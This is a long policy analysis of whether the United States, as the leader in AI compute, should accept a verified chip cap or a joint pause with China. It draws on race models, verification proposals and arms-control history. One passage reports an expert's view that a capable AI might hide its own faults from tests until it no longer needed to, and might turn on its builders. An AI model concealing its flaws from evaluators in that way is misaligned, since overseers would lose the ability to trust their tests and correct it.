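The follower in Gan's model is much weaker than China, with its own research running at 0.13 of the leader's pace. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that pace corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast follows almost the same rule.

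China has about one-eighth of America's compute, which implies a pace of 0.35, the square root of one-eighth. That is nearly three times the pace in the main example. The paper also reports results for stronger followers, all starting six months behind. The table below adds the compute ratio each pace implies.

| Follower's research pace (leader = 1) | Implied compute ratio | Catch-up time at the start | Last month of supportable cooperation |
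|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 58 to 1 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 14 to 1 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 6 to 1 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | Never |
| 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 4.4 months | Never |

A ratio of eight to one falls between the second and third rows. At that ratio, China would catch up in roughly eight months, and cooperation would be supportable until about month 5. The United States might reach eleven to one by the end of 2026, which would make cooperation supportable until about month 7. If the ratio fell to three to one, as in one of Rhodium Group's cases for 2030, an agreement probably could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

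Freezing China's chips is much more valuable on these figures. The eight-month window is longer than the 6.9 months the example requires, so the agreement would not run out of time if the window stayed that long. If the window shrank as in the model, the agreement would run out of time within half a year.

China's larger stock also makes it harder for the United States to slow down alone. To stay ahead, the United States would have to keep about 6% of its compute in research instead of less than 1%. The 6% figure is close to the share Parrack calculated.

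How much a leader needs inspectors also depends on how fast the follower's own research is. In the main example, that research is very slow. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause, but the leader then restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, a leader facing such a follower has little to fear from cheating and little need of inspectors. China's research probably isn't that slow, so this result may not hold for China.

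### Adding to the follower's chips or cutting the leader's

Two countries can reach equal numbers of chips if the follower gains some or the leader gives some up. A follower with as much compute as the leader has today, but still six months behind, would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start.

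A longer lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in chips. Gan calculates that, without diffusion, an agreement can start only if the leader is at least 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter of its compute. The minimum lead rises to 7.3 months against a rival with half its compute and 11.6 months against a rival with equal compute.

An equal ceiling need not have this effect, because it removes chips from the leader. The time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader depends on the follower's own chips and on what it can copy, and neither changes when the leader scraps hardware. Under the ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents in the first section, China would lose half its chips and need longer to catch up than it does today, even though the United States would have no more chips than China.

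The leader's cut would put it at a disadvantage when the agreement ended. To keep its lead after restarting, it has to progress at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With equal chips it would barely manage this, and diffusion would shrink its lead towards zero. But a leader with fewer chips would also take longer to make a secret advance, which gives the follower more time to respond. If a secret American advance becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months at full speed, the follower's time to respond runs out first, and cooperation in the main example ends at month 12.4.

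### The leader's share of control

In the main example, each country has an even chance of control in an open race, and the last supportable date is month 18.9. If the leader expects a 55% chance instead, the date is earlier, at month 10.8, and if it expects 60%, the date is month 2.9. If it expects 45%, the date is later, at month 25.7.

A follower that expects to lose the race gets less from keeping the agreement. With a 45% share, it values mutual restraint at 2.32 instead of 2.5, while successful cheating is still worth 3.2, so it has more reason to cheat. It will also pay for less monitoring.

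The United States has eight times China's compute, so it presumably expects more than half of the control if an agreement breaks down and a race follows. If so, it could make the agreement last longer by giving up some of its strength, but only if the cut outlasts the agreement, for instance because it has scrapped chips that take years to replace. If it had only switched chips off and could turn them back on as soon as the agreement broke down, both sides would expect the same result from a race as before.

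Whether this is a good trade for the leader depends on how long it needs the agreement. Putting a 45% share into Gan's formulas gives the leader a payoff, net of monitoring, of 1.25 at the start, compared with 1.64 at an even split. Part of the loss arises because the leader is more tempted to cheat, which takes more monitoring to deter. By month 18 the leader does better with the 45% share, getting 1.23 instead of 1.04, because the follower's window is then so short that giving it a larger stake saves a lot of monitoring.

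Month 25.7 overstates the benefit a little. It comes from comparing leaders that begin with different shares, but a leader deciding whether to give up five points would compare the treaty with racing with its original share. It would then pay for less monitoring, and the date would be closer to month 23. A bigger problem is that the model does not connect shares of control to numbers of chips, so there is no way to tell how deep a cut in chips would equal five points.

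### What a real agreement would give the leader

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Many existing models took more than that to train, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data.

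Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor how these chips were used and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, which have cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year.

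Monitoring chip production may be the most valuable part for the United States, since China might otherwise catch up in the 2030s. Under the draft, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would stop production. The United States and China could also jointly limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

The institute admits that its treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States could still run many more copies of its current models than China could. But it could no longer use its chips to build better models, the use for which a lead in compute matters most for the future. It would also have an equal vote with China on the council that governs the treaty.

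The clause on AI chip sales looks especially disadvantageous to the leader. Sales between members would be presumed approved, which would reverse American policy towards China. Inspectors would monitor the chips, but if the treaty collapsed, China would have a larger stock and could catch up sooner. Sales of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the council's unanimous consent, which gives the United States a veto.

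The other clause allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. These also need the council's unanimous consent, and the council would at first include only the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be informative, and each country could still use its own intelligence services, but this is a weak guarantee for a state that has given up its lead.

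Because data centres would keep their chips, the draft protects the leader only as long as the inspectors stay. The institute notes that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke out might need a decade or more to rebuild them. It chose the milder version to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Checking the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. States determined to cheat could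 probably get around the technical methods until much more research has been done.

Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections would prevent training but still let the chips answer questions. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment.

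Hidden chips are a harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), detecting them is the first part of verification to fail as forbidden projects get smaller. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. At the usable speed assumed in the first section, a site of that size could perform 10^24 operations in about three days but would need 79 years for 10^28. The low threshold in the institute's draft would therefore be far harder to police than a ban on only the largest runs.

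Public data are not enough to determine how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

The more compute the leader gives up, the better the verification it needs, because hidden chips matter more to it. With its present stock, the United States can largely ignore the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China. Under an equal cap of 1 million, hiding those chips would give China two-thirds more compute than the United States.

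### Whose secrets would inspection expose?

Inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying will usually learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. In their model, a deal needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both conditions. If inspection revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

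Arms control between the world wars shows that the need for inspections depends on what is being limited. The great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because spies could see the ships under construction. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of revealing how low its military stocks had fallen. AI resembles both cases. A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but the chips inside look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

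Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state, especially if the military or the government runs the sites. In an open country, a free press has already reported much of what inspectors might discover, and private companies own most of the relevant buildings. On this argument, China has more to lose from inspection. In an extreme case, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces because they would have helped the United States overthrow him.

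Openness does not remove the risk for the United States. In 1951 the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to confirm Soviet compliance. In AI, the leader has the more valuable technology to lose. Copying a leading model's weights would give China at once what it might otherwise need months to develop. A less dramatic leak would also help China catch up. In the simplified example at the start of this section, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the time China needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to about eight.

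Inspection therefore risks exposing mainly military and political secrets in China and mainly technology in the United States. Only the risk to the United States directly reduces what a verified limit is worth to the leader, because leaked technology would shrink the lead that gives it time to respond. Gan's calculations omit this risk because they count only the resources spent on monitoring. The margin for adding it is also small, since no agreement could start in the main example if leaks raised the cost of monitoring by about three-quarters.

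The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty used much narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

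Several proposals for AI follow the same approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest sites and check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Baker and colleagues want both countries to vet the monitoring devices and analyse the data in small computing centres that both can guard. The institute's draft would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices and would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites.

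A neutral body that both countries trusted could protect secrets further by reporting only whether each was complying. The institute's draft instead has the treaty organisation pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. That makes it harder for either to hide a violation but protects the leader's secrets less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recognises the conflict between openness and security in limits on military AI, but warns that such limits may bring little benefit without credible verification.

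Governments can also change their minds about how dangerous inspection is. The Soviet leadership dropped its long-standing objections to it in the 1980s, partly because it concluded that the army mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that expect each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections.

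## What does the leader gain if the race slows?

An agreement would also slow the leader's own AI development, but the leader may be safer if both sides slow down, because a state in a race takes risks that it would refuse if it had no rival. A slower race might also give China less reason to sabotage or attack American AI projects. The value of both gains depends largely on how dangerous advanced AI would be, and estimates of that vary widely.

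### How a race makes developers less careful

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay the bomb. Calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues worried until the first test. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

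*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's precaution level. An unsafe AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

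A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, it considers the rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rival would take complete precautions, because it could not lose. Suppose instead that two teams are bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1. Skill ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If a team cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the cut adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. A team benefits from cutting precautions until they fall to 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

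Neither team benefits from this. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both took complete precautions, but half of those wins now end in disaster. An agreement to take complete precautions would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5.

The danger grows with the number of teams and with enmity. In the same example, five bitter rivals would run an 80% risk, while two rivals with an enmity of 0.5 would run none. The danger can also grow with what teams know about skill. If skill ranges from 0 to 2, and so counts for more than precautions, two bitter rivals run no risk when they know nobody's skill, not even their own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own skill, and 42% if both know everything. A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and teams that learn they are closely matched do the same to get ahead.

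### What a lead does to the danger

When both sides' skills are public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the follower loses nothing by dropping every precaution, so its score equals its full skill. To stay in front, the leader can take precautions only as large as its lead. If its lead is 0.3, its precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes complete precautions.

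In this model, a side that is far enough ahead gains nothing from an agreement because it can already be safe without losing its lead, while a side that is narrowly ahead gains a great deal. The United States looks far ahead by chip count, but Dan Wang estimates that its best models lead by only six to nine months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a higher score makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. A race is "decisive" if a small difference in scores has a large effect on who wins. Suppose the leader is half a unit ahead and takes complete precautions. With a decisiveness of 1, a follower that drops all its precautions raises its chance of winning from 38% to 62%. With a decisiveness of 5, its chance rises from 8% to 92%, which gives it a much stronger incentive to drop them.

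Luck also changes the effect of openness. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy in a very decisive race, but safer in a less decisive one, because a follower that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In the earlier model, openness is often the more dangerous of the two.

A leader that does not know it leads may race anyway, as the United States did in the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The satellite race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months of Sputnik's launch in 1957.

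These results suggest that a side well ahead gains by letting its rival see the gap, which inspections under an agreement could reveal. If the lead is narrow and the race is decisive, inspections could increase competitive pressure unless the agreement also restrained both sides.

The leader's own precautions may also not be enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Even a leader that is far ahead then needs the follower to be careful as well.

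One result suggests that a leader could be safer with a smaller lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile follower close behind the leader gambles on it to get ahead, and the risk to both falls if the follower catches up. This supports a tighter cap on the leader only if China is that kind of follower and fewer American chips would close the gap.

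Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two companies and think it might apply to the United States and China. When the danger is high enough, the leader in their model races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. It stops without a treaty, because a disaster would end its own profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their best models before releasing them, since one company could build a large lead before the other responded.

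### When should the leader accept?

These models can be reduced to a comparison between two gambles. The leader should accept an agreement if

(1−q)·Vc > (1−p)·[s·Vw + (1−s)·Vl]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe in a race and q is the chance under the agreement. If there is no catastrophe, the leader wins the race with probability s. Winning is worth Vw to the leader, losing is worth Vl, and living under the agreement is worth Vc. A catastrophe is worth zero.

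Suppose Vw is 100, Vc is 70, Vl is 20 and q is 2%. The agreement is then worth 0.98 × 70, or 68.6. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values a race without catastrophe at 84, so it should accept only if p exceeds about 18%. If its chance of winning is 60%, the race is worth 68 at most, and it should accept even if racing carries no risk of catastrophe.

The table shows how high p must be for the leader to accept when one of these assumptions changes.

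| Change | 60% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any p | 18% |
| Agreement worth 60, not 70 | 14% | 30% |
| Losing worth 50, not 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 15% risk under the agreement, not 2% | 13% | 29% |
| Catastrophe worth −100, not 0 | 1% | 9% |

An 18% risk is extraordinarily high for a government to accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. It suggests that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they think falling behind would be worse. The 18% figure is so high because the example treats losing as nearly as bad as catastrophe. The worse a government considers catastrophe compared with losing, the closer the threshold comes to q, until the choice depends only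 on which path is less dangerous.

Estimates of p vary too widely to settle the question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave outcomes that severe at least a 10% chance. A leader with an 80% chance of winning should refuse at 5% or 15%, and accept at 25% or 75%, the two figures Gan uses for development at full speed.

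And q is not necessarily small. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under his group's plan for a verified slowdown. He still favours the plan because he thinks racing is much worse. Two people who agree on the value of winning and on America's chance of winning could still disagree about the treaty because they estimate p and q differently.

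The inequality also shows how tight a cap the leader should accept. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and p is 25%, it should accept any agreement worth more than 64 points. If p is 40%, the threshold falls to 51, so the leader should be willing to give up more to stop a more dangerous race.

The leader also has to account for the chance that the agreement fails. At a p of 25%, racing is worth 63 to this leader and the agreement is worth 68.6, so it should accept. But suppose the agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing soon, and the leader has given up so many chips that it would win the resumed race only half the time. That race would be worth 45, which lowers the agreement's value to 61.5, so the leader should refuse. A tight cap is therefore much easier to accept if the leader can rebuild its chip stock quickly.

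### Can a shared danger hold anyone back?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger would not stop a race already under way, because if the leader waits, its rival will deploy equally dangerous AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever goes first. With the values above, going first is then worth 50 to the leader and going second is worth 10, so it goes first. The leader would make the same choice at any risk short of certainty, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way.

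Tan's argument explains why the leader might not stop alone, but an agreement could still be worthwhile because it restrains both sides and so can make q lower than p. In a RAND model that Tan discusses, states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan also finds that sharing the winner's gains could remove the pressure to deploy early, because going second would no longer be so bad.

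In a model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses accepts none but is more likely to be overtaken. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 73% of the time if both raced or both paused. With moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the leader prefers a joint pause however mild the catastrophe. The follower joins only if it thinks the catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

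If the two sides are equal, that figure falls to about 0.8 for both. The leader can therefore make a joint pause acceptable to the follower by giving up some of its lead.

In this model, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, whereas in the inequality a better chance of winning made it less willing. The results differ because the leader in this model keeps its lead through the pause. It gives up little by agreeing to freeze its advantage, but would need a large reduction in danger to accept an agreement that took the advantage away.

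### Less reason for sabotage

The leader's chance of winning the race also depends on whether its rivals would let it win, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt. A state that built a very powerful AI could dominate the others if it kept control of the system and would endanger them if it lost control, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

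Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to corrupt training data. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. The United States has the largest data centres, which makes them obvious targets.

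If sabotage turned one in five American wins into losses, an 80% chance of winning would fall to 64%. The leader in the example should then accept an agreement once p exceeds about 4%, instead of 18%, even without counting any risk that sabotage leads to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on a treaty to halt development. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and they think fear of sabotage can restrain states without long negotiations. But they also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. If they are right, the leader cannot use its whole advantage anyway, so it gives up less by agreeing to a limit.

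In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), several contributors question parts of this argument. James Fearon thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or block every missile launched in return. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, China could survive an American victory in the race, so it would have less reason to bomb data centres to prevent one.

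But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Covert sabotage is also hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because it is hard to trace. One alternative Mueller suggests is reassuring rivals through openness or shared technology. A cap that visibly limits the leader would be strong reassurance, though the leader would have to give up a lot to provide it.

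Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could be more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before such AI exists, when states may misjudge each other. A pause would prolong that period. This objection is serious if a pause leaves each side guessing, but weaker if the pause includes inspections. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners.

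### Keeping the lead as time for safety work

If a large lead makes its holder safer, the United States could slow down by itself and still keep its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports this with rough figures from 2025. It estimates that a tenfold American advantage in compute equals one to two years of progress. The safety bills then under discussion in California and New York would add perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of rules might add another 1%. With both in place, companies that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

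By comparison, selling China advanced chips might have cut the advantage to about two to one. On this view, the leader can be cautious because it is ahead, and giving up chips would waste that lead.

The figures cover only testing and disclosure, and a long pause would cost far more. But a pause would also allow time for safety research. In Gan's model, six months of this research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by about 40%, and a year reduces it by about 64%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that even a short lead is valuable if the leader uses it to work on safety.

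*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that when the leader slows down alone, some domestic safety rules lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance for the world. One such rule, a monthly ceiling on risk, slows the leader most near the end of the race, when its AI is most dangerous. This lets the follower catch up, with equally dangerous systems. In the paper's model, three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in the last three months.

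Kokotajlo answers the fear of falling behind by arguing that slowing the United States slows China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. He proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Gan's model includes the same effect, but it only delays the follower, which eventually overtakes a leader that stays still.

What the leader gains therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to make such AI safe. Kokotajlo expects it will probably take more than a year, and is not sure that even a decade would be enough. That is longer than almost any estimate of the American lead. People who agree with him therefore need China to stop as well, while those who think a few months of extra testing would suffice have good reason to keep the lead and use it.

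His plan would also let other countries and companies catch up, because he does not want one government or a few companies to control the most capable AI. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so the United States would accept limits on development and also give up much of its lead in methods.

### A danger to its owner

Kokotajlo compares his plan to nuclear non-proliferation, where a leading power also restrained itself to get a deal. But he thinks a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to explode on the country that owns it, while advanced AI, under current conditions, would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. AI could also help a president or a company seize power at home, which nuclear weapons are poorly suited to do.

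In the same interview, Rodriguez raised a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asked why developers could not fix such problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo answered that a capable system might recognise its own faults and hide them until it no longer needed to. Tests would then make the system seem safer than it was. There may be little time to find better methods, since his median forecast is that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028.

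If he is right, a state that limits its AI chips gives up some protection against its enemies, as it would by scrapping warheads, but it also reduces a danger to itself. The country with the most compute is the most likely to build the first uncontrollable AI, so cutting American chips could lower p more than cutting the same number of Chinese ones.

However, the danger comes from how the chips are used. A strict limit on training and research could protect the United States from its own AI while leaving it the chips to run existing models. The leader therefore has a reason to prefer limits on use, provided both sides can verify them. The case for giving up chips is stronger if the leader doubts that such limits would hold in China or at home.

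## Have stronger powers accepted deeper cuts before?

Several arms agreements have required much more of one side than of the other. The closest precedents for a tighter cap on AI chips are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990. In all four, the side that accepted the harder terms was less far ahead than it appeared from the numbers, or had its own reasons to want fewer weapons.

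### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that then dominated naval warfare. Britain still had the biggest fleet, but the United States had the largest economy, and a programme Congress approved in 1916 would have put its fleet ahead of Britain's by the mid-1920s. Even the British Admiralty projected that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race, according to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

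US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921 with a much bolder offer than the other delegations expected. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships for at least ten years and scrap their unfinished ones and many older ones. The United States would give up 15 new ships, some over 80% complete, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

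The table gives the offer in thousands of tons, the measure Hughes used for fleets. It counts unfinished ships at their planned size, and the British figures include some old ships Britain had already scrapped.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships before the offer | 728 | 1,016 | 460 |
| Older ships to scrap | 228 | 411 | 160 |
| New ships to give up | 618 | 172 | 289 |
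| Ships to keep | 501 | 604 | 300 |
| Cut, counting completed ships only | 31% | 40% | 35% |
| Cut, counting new ships too | 63% | 49% | 60% |

The United States made the deepest cut if unfinished ships are counted, but the smallest if only completed ships are. The choice of baseline would also matter for AI chips. Because American companies buy most of the world's new chips, a baseline that included chips on order would make the American cut look larger than one that counted only installed chips.

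Britain would keep 22 ships at first, the United States 18 and Japan 10, The Spectator (1921) reported that month. As new ships replaced old ones, the limits would settle at 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval leaders had come prepared to abandon most of their building programme, but they wanted 70% of the American fleet's strength rather than the 60% this ratio allowed.

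Hughes had an advantage in that argument because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams. Herbert Yardley, who ran the bureau, described this in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65% but, if necessary, to accept 60% in return for a freeze on Pacific fortifications. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with little fear that Japan would walk out. He might have held out anyway, but few negotiators learn the other side's minimum terms during the talks. In negotiations over AI, China could just as easily be the side that learns its rival's minimum terms.

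Japan accepted the 60% ratio in return for a British and American freeze on strengthening bases in the western Pacific, though Britain could still fortify Singapore and the United States could still fortify Hawaii. Neither Britain nor the United States had wanted to pay for the bases. American plans for a war with Japan required the fleet to cross the Pacific, so the freeze made an early American offensive much harder. Maurer concludes that Japan ended up with naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

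Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for, because it was nearly finished. To compensate, the Americans and the British each completed two modern battleships that Hughes's proposal would not have allowed.

#### A concession that Congress might have forced anyway

President Warren Harding had campaigned for a big navy, but opposition to the cost was growing in Congress. America's Best History, a popular history website, credits Senator William Borah with leading the congressional push for talks. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" to the other powers at first, but that the United States would race if they refused. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed the plan with him, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept it. A refusal would also have helped Harding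 by giving Congress a reason to pay for the ships.

The United States was therefore offering to scrap ships that it might never have finished. Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that the treaty may even have been irrelevant, since domestic politics would have held back all three navies. Maurer disagrees. The British government had reluctantly decided to compete if talks failed, and most of those involved expected a treaty that would let the United States finish its programme. Another year of work would also have made several ships much harder to scrap. Maurer's argument is more convincing, because opponents in Congress might have given way if they had seen Britain and Japan building larger ships.

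In return for giving up its unfinished ships, the United States got naval parity with Britain, an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, and a treaty in which Japan promised to respect China's independence.

Britain may be the better comparison for a country that leads in chips. It had the largest fleet in the world but agreed to let the United States match it, because it owed the Americans large war debts and expected to lose its lead unless it spent heavily. Admiral John Jellicoe had estimated that a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships would cost £14 million a year to run, before the cost of new ships. A leader in chips might likewise give up its lead if it expected its rival to catch up in the 2030s.

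The treaty also shifted competition to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Hughes had proposed limiting these too, but the powers could not agree, and Japan and France built more of them to make up for their smaller battle fleets. A cap on chips could similarly push both sides to work harder on algorithms.

### SALT I

By 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States and was still building them. The interim agreement on offensive weapons froze both sides' launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The limits for submarine-launched missiles were 710 and 950. Each side could reach its submarine limit only by retiring older missiles, so the United States could have about 1,710 missiles in total and the Soviet Union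 about 2,358, or 38% more.

Neither side had to make deep cuts, but the United States accepted a lower ceiling than its rival while leading in other respects. It had about 450 B-52 bombers against 190 Soviet heavy bombers, and the agreement did not cover bombers. It also led in MIRVs, warheads that share one missile but can each hit a different target. Fitting these to its Minuteman missiles would raise the number of warheads on them from about 1,100 to 2,100 without adding launchers.

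The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written by the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recommended defending these terms by comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, instead of with an ideal agreement. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next missile submarine would not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones in five years without the agreement, which limited it to 62.

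Senator Henry Jackson objected that the deal locked in a four-to-one Soviet advantage in payload, the weight that missiles can carry. Kissinger replied in his *Backchannel Message* from the Moscow summit that the Soviets could have had everything the agreement gave them without it, and that it stopped nothing the United States had planned. Compared with having no agreement, the United States gave up very little by accepting the lower ceiling.

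These documents are arguments for a deal that Kissinger negotiated himself, but even according to the briefing notes, the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway. If so, that part of the freeze was worth little. The leader in chips would face the same problem in judging a cap on China, because a cap higher than China's factories could reach would not restrain the country.

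The larger weakness, which appeared later, was that the agreement did nothing to preserve the American advantages that its unequal limits were offsetting. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, explains that the higher Soviet limits made up for American advantages in warheads and accuracy. But the agreement allowed both sides to modernise, and the Soviet Union was developing its own large, accurate missiles with MIRVs. The United States had tried to negotiate limits on MIRVs, but the two sides could not agree on what to restrict or whether to allow inspections. Once the Soviet Union caught up in technology, it would still have more missiles.

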